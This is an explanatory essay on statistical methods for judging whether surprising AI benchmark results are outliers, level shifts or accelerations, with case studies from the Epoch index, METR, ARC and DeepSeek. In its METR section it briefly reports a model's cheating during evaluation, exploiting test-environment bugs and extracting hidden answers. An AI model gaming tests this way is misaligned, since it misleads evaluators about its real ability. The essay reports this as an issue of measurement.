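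The evidence for an outlier is less sensitive to the trend estimate. If the next score falls exactly on the estimated trend, estimating that trend from ten scores, with σ known, lowers the odds for an outlier only from 77:1 to about 60:1. All these figures assume that the trend is a straight line. If growth was already accelerating, both new scores would be above the line without any jump, and neither explanation would be correct.

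### How much of the surprise to carry forward

A forecaster predicting the next score must decide both whether to let the surprise influence the estimated trend and whether to add the surprise to the forecast.

Hendry and Santos show that if the series has not changed, putting an indicator on the last observation alone barely increases the variance of the forecast error, because the increase is proportional to 1/T². If the forecaster also keeps the indicator on for the next date, carrying the surprise forward, the variance doubles from about σ² to 2σ².

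They calculate that removing the last observation from the estimates becomes worthwhile once an outlier is larger than about one σ. An 8-point outlier left in the laboratory's data would raise the trend's forecast for the next score by about 0.8 points with 40 earlier scores and by 2.9 points with ten.

Whether to carry the surprise forward depends on the probability that it was a shift. Hendry and Santos do not calculate this, but it takes only a few steps. Let the true size of the jump be δ, so that the surprise y₀ is δ plus noise. With probability p the jump is a location shift and continues, and otherwise it is an outlier and disappears. If the forecaster carries forward a share k of the surprise, the average squared error of the next forecast is

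p(1 − k)²δ² + (1 − p)k²δ² + (1 + k²)σ²

The first term is the error from carrying forward too little of a real shift. The second is the error from carrying forward part of an outlier. The third is the noise in the next score plus the share of the surprise's noise that enters the forecast.

Ignoring the surprise (k = 0) gives an average squared error of pδ² + σ². Carrying it forward in full (k = 1) gives (1 − p)δ² + 2σ². The second figure is smaller only if

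p > 1/2 + σ²/(2δ²)

A forecaster can also choose a share between 0 and 1. The average squared error is lowest at

k = pδ²/(δ² + σ²)

| Size of jump | Probability of a shift needed to carry it forward in full | Best share if p is 50% | Typical error: ignore | Typical error: carry in full | Typical error: best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points (1σ) | 100% | 25% | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 4 points (2σ) | 63% | 40% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
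| 6 points (3σ) | 56% | 45% | 4.7 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 8 points (4σ) | 53% | 47% | 6.0 | 6.3 | 4.6 |

*Typical errors are root mean squared errors in points, for p = 50% and noise of 2 points.*

For an 8-point jump, carrying the full jump forward is better than ignoring it if a shift is even slightly more likely than an outlier. For a jump of one σ, carrying it forward is never better, because even when the shift is certain, this adds as much error from noise as it removes.

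The best share reduces the typical error considerably, but the resulting forecast falls between the two likely outcomes. With p at 50%, the laboratory would predict a score 3.8 points above the old trend, although it expects the score to be either about 0 or about 8 points above it. The forecast will probably be about 4 points too high or too low. A single range around 3.8 would be misleading, so the laboratory should also report the two likely ranges and their probabilities.

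The forecaster observes only y₀ and must use it in place of δ. If jumps of every size are equally plausible, as in the odds calculation, the best share to carry forward is p, and the threshold for carrying the surprise forward in full is 50%. For an 8-point surprise, this makes little difference. But if the laboratory noticed the score only because it was the most surprising of many, y₀ probably overstates δ, and the laboratory should carry forward less.

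The rule also needs a value for p, which can't be estimated from the latest score and has to come from other evidence, such as the outcomes of past surprises. p then changes with the next score. If p was 50% after the +8, a following score of +4 raises it to about 66%, and a score back on the old trend lowers it to about 1%.

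## How can AI results be made into a series that these methods can read?

The laboratory's 40 scores come at regular intervals from one unchanging test with no maximum score, and the laboratory records every model it trains. Published results for real AI models often meet none of these conditions.

### Uneven dates and maximum scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's table of 1 September 2026 contains only 18 records (scores higher than any earlier model's) from GPT-4 in March 2023 onwards. GPT-4's record stood for 352 days, while the one set by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stood for 16.

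If an analyst numbers the records 1, 2, 3 and so on and treats them as evenly spaced, steady progress can look like a breakthrough when the gap between two records is long. At 14 points a year, a record set 16 days after the previous one would gain 0.6 points, and one set after 352 days would gain 13.5. The analyst can avoid this by measuring the trend in calendar time while still giving each release its own indicators.

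Percentage scores cause a different problem because they cannot exceed 100%. If the trend predicts 95%, a result can beat it by at most 5 points. After a perfect score, a location shift and a slope change both predict another score near 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100% on three benchmarks. Later models could score lower on these tests, but not much higher.

Analysts often replace a share p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no ceiling. A rise from 50% to 58% adds 0.32 to the log-odds, and a rise from 90% to 98% adds 1.69. But the noise also grows as scores approach 100%. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer raises the log-odds of a 98% score by 0.70, and a perfect score has infinite log-odds.

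A single benchmark also makes a short series, because benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. An index gets around this by using models that took both old and new tests to put the tests on a common scale. For a similar index of mathematics results, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) models the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

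1/(1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The ability θ has no upper limit. For the general index, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The essay *General capability* objects that the size of a point on this scale depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ, and that people design benchmarks in response to the models available at the time. The objection matters most for slope changes, because stretching part of the scale can create or remove a bend in a line. Stretching preserves the order of the scores, so a model that scored below its predecessor would still score below it.

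### Choosing the best of many models

Readers usually hear about a model because it did well. If 20 models are equally good and their scores differ only by Normal noise, the best score will still be about 1.9σ above the average. There is about a 37% chance that at least one score is more than 2σ above the average.

| Number of equally good models | Average height of the best | Chance that one passes 2σ | Chance that one passes 3σ | Chance that one passes 4σ |
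|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 1.2σ | 11% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 1.9σ | 37% | 2.7% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 90% | 13% | 0.3% |

*Calculated for independent Normal noise.*

If the laboratory retested the best of the 20 models, that model's expected score would be the average. Picking the best model could easily produce a 4-point surprise (2σ), but would rarely produce the 8-point one, even from 100 models. To limit the chance of any false alarm among 20 models to 1%, the laboratory would need a cut-off of about 3.3σ. It can make this correction because it knows how many models it trained, but a reader of a published result often does not know how many training runs, settings or tests the developer tried.

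The organisations that collect results also choose what to measure. METR tests what AI systems can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat the published measurements as a complete record of the most capable models, and it listed no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives priority to the most advanced models, so its coverage of small ones is patchier. This makes it harder to tell whether one small model's score is unusual for its size.

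### Why records hide one-off results

A record series shows only the best result so far, so it can never fall. Even if models never improved, the average record would climb from 1.9σ after 20 models to 2.5σ after 100, because more models had been tried.

Record scores also make outliers hard to recognize. Suppose the laboratory's old trend rises by one point per model and reaches 40 at the fortieth model, but that model scores 48. The table leaves out noise.

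| | Model 39 | Model 40 | Model 41 | Model 42 | Model 44 | Model 48 | Model 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier, every score | 39 | 48 | 41 | 42 | 44 | 48 | 49 |
| Outlier, record so far | 39 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| Location shift, both series | 39 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 52 | 56 | 57 |

In the record series, the outlier becomes a step followed by a plateau. The record is 8 points above the old trend, then 7, then 6, so it looks like a temporary change that fades slowly. The outlier and shift forecasts for model 41 differ by 8 points when the laboratory uses every score, but by only one point, or half of σ, when it uses records. With records, the next result is therefore little help in distinguishing an outlier from a shift.

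The best remedy is to search all comparable releases for outliers. If only records are available, the gains after the jump are the evidence for whether it was an outlier or a location shift. After an outlier, there are no new records until the trend catches up, which takes about eight models here, whereas after a location shift they continue at the old pace.

A table that lists only new records makes the plateau harder to see, because it leaves out the models that failed to set one. Epoch AI therefore checked its results on several versions of the data. One version carries each record forward daily until the next, which makes the plateau visible but repeats the same result many times. Step-indicator saturation would find a step at every record in this series, because there is no noise in between. Another version draws a straight line from each record to the next. This stops frequent releases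 from looking like fast progress, but it turns every jump into a ramp and fills in earlier days using a record that had not yet been set.

### The first reasoning models

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the record score had risen from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3.0 points a year. Extending that trend to the release date gives 130.7, and o1-mini scored 136.6, about 6 points higher. The standard deviation of later records around Epoch's trend for reasoning models was about 1.2 points, so by that measure o1-mini's score was about 5σ above the earlier trend.

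The next record could have shown which of the three interpretations of that surprise was right. The table compares it and some later records with three forecasts. The first returns to the old line, the second keeps the 6-point gain but grows at the old rate, and the third starts from o1-mini and grows by 15 points a year.

| Record | Date | Old line | Location shift | Slope of 15 a year | Actual score |
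|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 131.5 | 137.4 | 140.6 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 132.3 | 138.3 | 144.9 | 144.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 134.2 | 140.2 | 154.4 | 153.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 135.9 | 141.9 | 162.7 | 162.5 |

*Forecasts calculated from Epoch's scores. An older edition of the index put GPT-4 at 125.8, which makes the old rate 3.3 points a year and the first two forecasts for o1 131.6 and 137.5.*

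If o1-mini had been an outlier on a line rising by 3 points a year, its record should have stood for about two years. o1 broke it after 96 days, scoring 11 points above the old line. o1 was also 5 points above the forecast for a location shift, so the evidence already favoured faster growth, though not any particular rate. Someone who attributed the whole September surprise to faster growth since June would have estimated 29 points a year. A forecast at that rate was only 1.6 points too high for o1, but almost 8 points too high for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

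The figure of 15 points a year comes from a later Epoch analysis of data up to December 2025, so its success in the first three rows is to be expected. Claude Fable 5 is a fairer test, and the forecast missed its score by 0.2 points. The index did not exist in 2024, so nobody could have made the comparison then.

Pooling every release could have made o1-mini look like an outlier in early December, because the 20 other models that Epoch's table lists as released between o1-mini and o1 all scored below o1-mini. But none of the 20 was a reasoning model, so their scores gave no evidence about whether the new method would keep working. OpenAI's "mini" models, its smaller and cheaper versions, are a better comparison. Their scores rose from 126.9 for GPT-4o mini to 136.6 for o1-mini, 141.5 for o3-mini and 146.4 for o4-mini. GPT-5 mini then scored 145.9, a small fall that a record series would omit.

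The old line is also less reliable than it looks because it starts from a record score. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.9, about 4 points below the March version. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 90% interval for the March version runs from 120.8 to 130.1. A line from the June version to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by about 8 points a year instead of 3. Even so, o1-mini is almost 5 points above this line and o1 almost 9, so the outlier reading fails with either line. But the change in slope shrinks from about fivefold to about twofold.

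Nielsen and Qian's one-pass rule for step-indicator saturation, applied to distances from the 3-point line with σ set at 1.2, marks a shift when two neighbouring records differ by about 4.4 points or more. It would mark o1-mini and o1 but nothing afterwards, because no single later gain was large enough, even though the records climbed another 15 points relative to that line by June 2026. With a base model that has only one slope, the rule would detect two jumps and miss the lasting acceleration.

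Epoch AI forecasts future records from the faster trend. Its forecast for 12 November 2026 is 168.0, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. A new record within that range would not be evidence of another change in the trend, however far it exceeded the previous record.

### Why Epoch dated the break to April 2024

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to five months before the first reasoning models. It took 17 records from an older edition of the index, tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose the one that minimized the squared residuals, 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it excludes the release of o1-mini.

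Epoch required the two lines to meet at the break, so the fit could only approximate a sudden jump by starting the steeper line earlier. Epoch's separate lines for reasoning and other models, fitted in September 2026, show how large this effect can be. The lines were 4.7 points apart on the day o1-mini came out, and they meet in early February 2024 if extended backwards, seven months before the jump.

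But the method probably doesn't fully explain the early date. Among models without reasoning, the record rose by 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4 and then by 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025. Progress had already sped up before September 2024, unless GPT-4's high score made progress in the first of those years look slower than it was.

The statistical evidence for a break in that analysis was moderate. The data were 5.7 times as likely under a bent line as under a straight one (a Bayes factor of 5.7), and the bent line scored better on the Bayesian information criterion in about 80% of resampled data sets. Epoch AI counted the break date as one ordinary coefficient, which doesn't fully account for the extra chances to fit noise when searching thousands of dates. It also did not compare the bent line with smooth exponential growth. Epoch AI has acknowledged that assuming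 a single breakpoint is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more gradual.

Epoch AI's later report, which compared eight kinds of curve, dealt with both problems. Epoch fitted each curve to early data, tested it on later data, and repeated this as the data grew. For three of four measures of capability, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models showing a one-off jump and growth two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

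The first Epoch analysis used segmented regression and the second used cross-validation; neither used indicator saturation. In the second, the winning statistical model also used information that is not in the scores, because Epoch sorted the AI models by type before fitting the lines. A saturation search would have had to find that division from the scores alone.

### Jumps that come from measurement

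A change in measurement can produce a location shift even when the models stay the same. The capabilities index moves whenever Epoch adds benchmarks, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that it added seven in summer 2026. In June, ProPakistani reported index scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, Epoch listed them at 162.5 and 161.7. Anyone who added scores from the revised scale to ones copied earlier would have built a false rise of a point or more into the series. Downloading the whole series again after each revision avoids this.

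METR's main measure has had larger revisions. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimates it by fitting a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On 3 March 2026 METR removed a mistaken penalty that had made the curves too shallow. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older ones less. METR (2026) put growth at about sixfold in nine months, so a 20% cut equals about a month of progress. Because the error was largest for the newest models, it would have looked like a small acceleration at the end of the series.

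Other reasonable choices change the estimate more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes without the public ones, mostly because it did very well on a handful of research tasks. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Better results can even lower the estimate. When METR replaced every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper.

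The task lengths are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of human timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, so the lengths of the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated, for the same reason that the top score among 20 models is. Correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR considers the correction very uncertain. METR (2026) also expanded the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and found the trend somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer had measured human times.

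METR (2026) calculated three values for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating, which included exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden answers.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

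METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 16 months of progress at the pace METR had described. Depending on which value they used, an analyst could find no surprise or a very large one in the same test runs. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend. That is sensible for judging one model, but a value chosen because it agrees with the trend cannot be evidence that the trend has held.

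The software around a model can affect results as much as the scoring does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the test. The standard harness treats all developers' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

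| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already reported the effect for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Even so, many reports of GPT-6 Astra's release compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out the mismatch and admitted that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. Of the apparent 92-point gain, 55 points remained on the standard harness and 37 came from the change of harness.

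A gain of 55 points is still large, and ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in the capabilities of leading models. ARC Prize also studied how the model played the games, but Astra added only one observation to the series of scores, which was not yet enough to show a step.

If a series switched to the new harness with Astra, step-indicator saturation might correctly find a lasting shift at that date, but that would not show whether the models had improved. Analysts can normally correct for such a switch by testing some models with both harnesses and subtracting the difference, but that would not work here because the difference ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 81 at low effort. ARC Prize plans to report labeled results from both harnesses for future models, so analysts can keep a separate series for each.

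## What explains a small model that does unexpectedly well?

A small model's unexpectedly high score has four main explanations, each of which leads to different predictions. The measurement may be faulty, for example if the test questions leaked into the training data. The gain may be real but confined to one test. The score may reflect ordinary progress, if developers need less computing each year to reach a given score and the forecaster underestimated how fast that amount falls. Or developers may have found something that starts a new regime, in which small models stay above the old efficiency trend.

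| Explanation | New questions of the same kind | Other tests | Later small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty measurement | Score falls | No gain | Back on trend, unless they share the fault |
| Gain confined to one test | Score holds | Little or no gain | High on that test only |
| Ordinary progress | Score holds | Gain | On the efficiency trend |
| New regime | Score holds | Gain | Above the efficiency trend |

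The next score on the same test may not help explain the result. If the leaked questions stay in the training data, later models will also score too high, and step-indicator saturation will detect a lasting shift unrelated to ability. Two explanations can also apply to the same model.

### How much progress was due anyway?

"Efficiency" can refer to training compute, the number of parameters or the price of using the model, and a model that is efficient by one measure is often inefficient by another. In April 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them (its active parameters) for each token, or piece of text. It outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, a model 7.5 months older, and took about a tenth as much compute to train. But it cost more to use, because its price per token was similar and its answers were much longer.

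If the training compute needed to reach a fixed score falls by a factor of r each year, it takes ln S / ln r years to fall by a factor of S.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Time for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

Suppose a new model matches a year-old one with a tenth of the training compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance usually falls by a factor of 3 each year, the saving is more than three times what the trend predicts. If the usual factor is 16, the new model is slightly behind the trend.

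All four rates come from published estimates. The lowest is an older one for 2012 to 2023 that covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the fall at 6 times a year, using the equation

C = k ln F + b

A model's capability rises with its training compute at a rate k, and also depends on b, the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Epoch estimated k from three families of Llama models, with four models in each. Using these estimates, the compute needed fell by a factor of 4, 5 or 20 a year, depending on the family, with a full uncertainty range of 1 to 50. When Epoch looked only at the models with the best algorithms for their date, the central estimate rose to 9.

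The two highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, the paper measures how fast the least compute any model had used to reach that level fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

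The higher figure depends heavily on one level, 45 points. In the full post, the compute needed to reach that level fell 30,000-fold a year, estimated from six models released within seven months. Leaving it out lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25. The method also favours models with underestimated compute, because it always picks the lowest figure. An early version gave about 200 times a year, largely because the compute estimates for a couple of models were wrong.

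A commenter on the post objected that the result depended on two inefficient large models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. MIRI's researcher reran the analysis without them and got estimates of 16 and 44 times, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still thought the estimates were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, but agreed that 3 times was too low. The researcher's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

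DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in September 2025 after training that used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. MIRI's researcher also predicted in the post that within a year some model would reach 65 with about a twentieth as many, and the commenter predicted about a thirteenth. Current scores can't be used to check these forecasts because the index has changed. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* compares open models on the October 2026 version, and the best of them scores only 46.

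### Price and parameter count

Estimates of how fast prices fall depend on whether they adjust for the number of tokens each model uses. MIRI's post found that the price per token for a given score fell by a factor of 37 a year at the median level. It also cites Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, who adjusted for token use and found that prices fell by a factor of only 5 to 10 a year. After they removed the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, the factor was about 3. Price also doesn't track model size closely. In the October comparison, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 46 and 45 with about 40 billion active parameters each, but GLM-5.3 cost 15 times as much per task.

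The best-known estimate for parameter count comes from *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). It defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well, divided by the model's actual number. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the trend was fitted to 29 open models, and the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a model needs only a tenth of the parameters to perform equally well after about 11 months. Training compute doesn't necessarily fall by the same factor, because developers can make up for a smaller model by training it on more data.

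The densing law is based on common benchmarks, and it fails on at least one kind of test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The law implied that accuracy should rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month for models of a given size. It rose by 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though models of the same size improved on reasoning benchmarks. It would therefore be surprising for a small model to match a large one on obscure facts, even though matching it at mathematics may be on trend.

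### Microsoft's Phi models and fresh questions

Microsoft trained its small Phi language models partly on synthetic text, which is text written by other AI models. The Phi models did so well on public benchmarks that many researchers suspected contamination, meaning that test questions or close copies had entered the training data.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with new questions. Zhang and colleagues had people write 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The problems were similar to those in GSM8k, a benchmark of school mathematics problems that had been public since 2021. The researchers checked that the two sets were equally hard. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones. People asked to pick the one new problem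 out of five were right 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.

Almost every Phi model did worse on the new questions, while the leading large models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, scored 6 points lower on the new questions. But it still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama2-70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Measurement error therefore explains a small part of Phi-2's score, and most of its unexpectedly good performance remained on the new questions.

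Leaked questions were probably not the only problem. Zhang and colleagues found that models more likely to reproduce GSM8k's questions also tended to lose more points on the new ones, but the correlation was only 0.36. They suggest that some developers collected training data resembling the benchmark, or trained several versions and kept the one that scored highest. Either practice would also inflate the scores of a developer's later models.

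Phi-4, a later Phi model, averaged 91.8 out of 150 points on a mathematics competition from November 2024, or 61% of the available points. HackerNoon's *Small Language Models Are Closing the Gap on Large Models* misreports this as solving 91.8% of the problems. The questions were newer than the model's training data, so leaks can't explain the score.

It is harder to say whether Phi-2 was also ahead of the efficiency trend. It had 25 times fewer parameters than Llama2-70B, which was only five months older, while the densing law would predict a saving of about 3 times over that period. But if Llama2-70B was inefficient for its size, the comparison overstates Phi-2's lead. Epoch AI cites the Phi models as an example of how synthetic data can reduce the compute a model needs, and many developers now use such data. An efficiency trend consists of many such improvements, so even a real breakthrough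 starts a new regime only if it is larger than the usual ones or makes others come faster.

### Random rewards on Qwen models

In 2025 many researchers reported that reinforcement learning had made small Qwen models much better at mathematics. In this training, the model attempts a problem, a program rewards correct answers, and rewarded answers become more likely. The obvious control is to assign rewards at random.

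*Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using either correct or random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards and by 21.4 points with random ones. Almost three quarters of the gain therefore did not depend on rewarding correct answers. Noise can't account for this, since the choice of 500 questions gives a score a standard deviation of only about 2 points. Under random rewards, however, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gain mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

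Researchers disagree about why the model improves. One group found signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Another group attributed the gains to clipping, a limit on how far one training step can change the model, which they thought strengthened Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in computer code. A third group argued that clipping has too weak an effect to explain the gains, which depend instead on how strong the model already is.

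The contamination evidence does not settle the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the model's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because the MATH benchmark's training and validation sets are so similar. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that random rewards could also change OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one experiment the input was a string of random tokens, so there was no problem to remember, but the outcome still depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. This suggests the training can bring out an ability the model already has.

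Whichever account is right, a laboratory that trained only Qwen models and tested them only on MATH-500 would have seen its scores jump and stay high, and might have wrongly credited a reward scheme that contributed little. The same scheme would then have produced disappointing results on another model family.

Claims that a small model does unexpectedly well are harder to check on smaller tests. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so if a model can solve a quarter of problems at that level, its score has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Repeating the training and testing with different random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices) shows how much of a gain came from luck in one run, but it doesn't remove the luck in which 30 questions the organisers chose.

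### Tiny models on ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 preceded the games in ARC-AGI-3. Each of their tasks shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a network with 27 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than a small language model has. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 examples and reported strong results on ARC, sudoku and mazes. They attributed the results to a brain-inspired design in which two levels work at different speeds, and presented it as a challenge to the dominant approach to AI.

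The two-level design turned out to matter less than its designers thought. According to *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), later analyses suggest that most of the gain came from recurrence, or running the same network repeatedly to refine its answer. The Tiny Recursive Model kept the recurrence, dropped the two levels, and did as well or better with 7 million parameters. A laboratory that had copied the hierarchy because of the original score would have copied a part that wasn't the main source of the gain.

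Recurrence may not be the whole explanation either. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) points out that the original study trained its model on many rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of each puzzle and took a majority vote over many attempts. That study had not fully measured how much the voting contributed.

*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) reports a score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for the Tiny Recursive Model, ahead of three large language models from early 2025, o3-mini-high (3.0%), DeepSeek-R1 (1.3%) and Claude 3.7 (0.7%). With 120 tasks, 7.8% is about nine tasks and 3.0% is about four, a gap of only about 1.7 standard errors if the two results are independent. Large models have since moved far ahead, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1.

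Small specialized models have kept improving too. In September 2026, Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* described a network with 75 million parameters that, by the company's own account, solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

Ordinary progress in efficiency can't explain a saving that large. Four hours on an H100 allows at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ calculations, roughly 250,000 times fewer than the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Even if efficiency improved 16-fold every year, a saving of that size would take about four and a half years. Cognizant's model could use so little computation because it learned only ARC puzzles. Its developers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the network. They also trained it on altered copies of the puzzles, as the Tiny Recursive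 Model's developers did.

The model scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, less than a quarter of its ARC-AGI-1 score, whereas Opus 4.6 scored almost three quarters as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1. Several groups have now obtained good ARC results from tiny networks, so the original result was not an outlier. But the gain is limited to puzzles of this kind, and Cognizant does not claim that such models can replace general ones.

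### Was DeepSeek-V3 on the existing cost curve?

DeepSeek-V3 was surprising because it was cheap to train. It is a large model, with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024 and put its training cost at $5.58 million. A month later the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia's share price fell sharply.

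In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of the rival developer Anthropic, argued that V3 was not a breakthrough, though he accepted that DeepSeek had come close to the leading US models in some respects at lower cost. He reasoned that the cost of training a model of given ability had been falling about 4 times a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less. V3 was weaker than those models, which he estimated was worth another factor of 2. He therefore considered a saving of about 8 times "totally normal" (quoted in Data Center Dynamics, *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*).

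The figures roughly agree. Eight times $5.58 million is about $45 million, and Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Amodei's conclusion depends on the rate he assumed. By the same reasoning, a threefold annual fall would predict a saving of about sixfold and put V3 slightly ahead of trend, while a sixteenfold annual fall would predict a 32-fold saving and put V3 well behind. He was also not a neutral judge, since he was defending export controls on chips and his company competes with DeepSeek.

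The cost figure is also open to challenge. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called it misleading because it left out research, experiments and data. Those omissions are a good reason not to treat $5.58 million as the cost of building a DeepSeek. They matter less for Amodei's comparison if his figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet left out the same things.

A stronger objection is that training cost was not the only surprise. DeepSeek also described R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first being trained on worked examples. A commenter in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion of the essay, quotes ARC Prize's view that R1-Zero was "significantly more important than R1" and asks whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down. V3 could have been exactly on the cost curve even if R1-Zero revealed a cheaper way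 to produce reasoning models.

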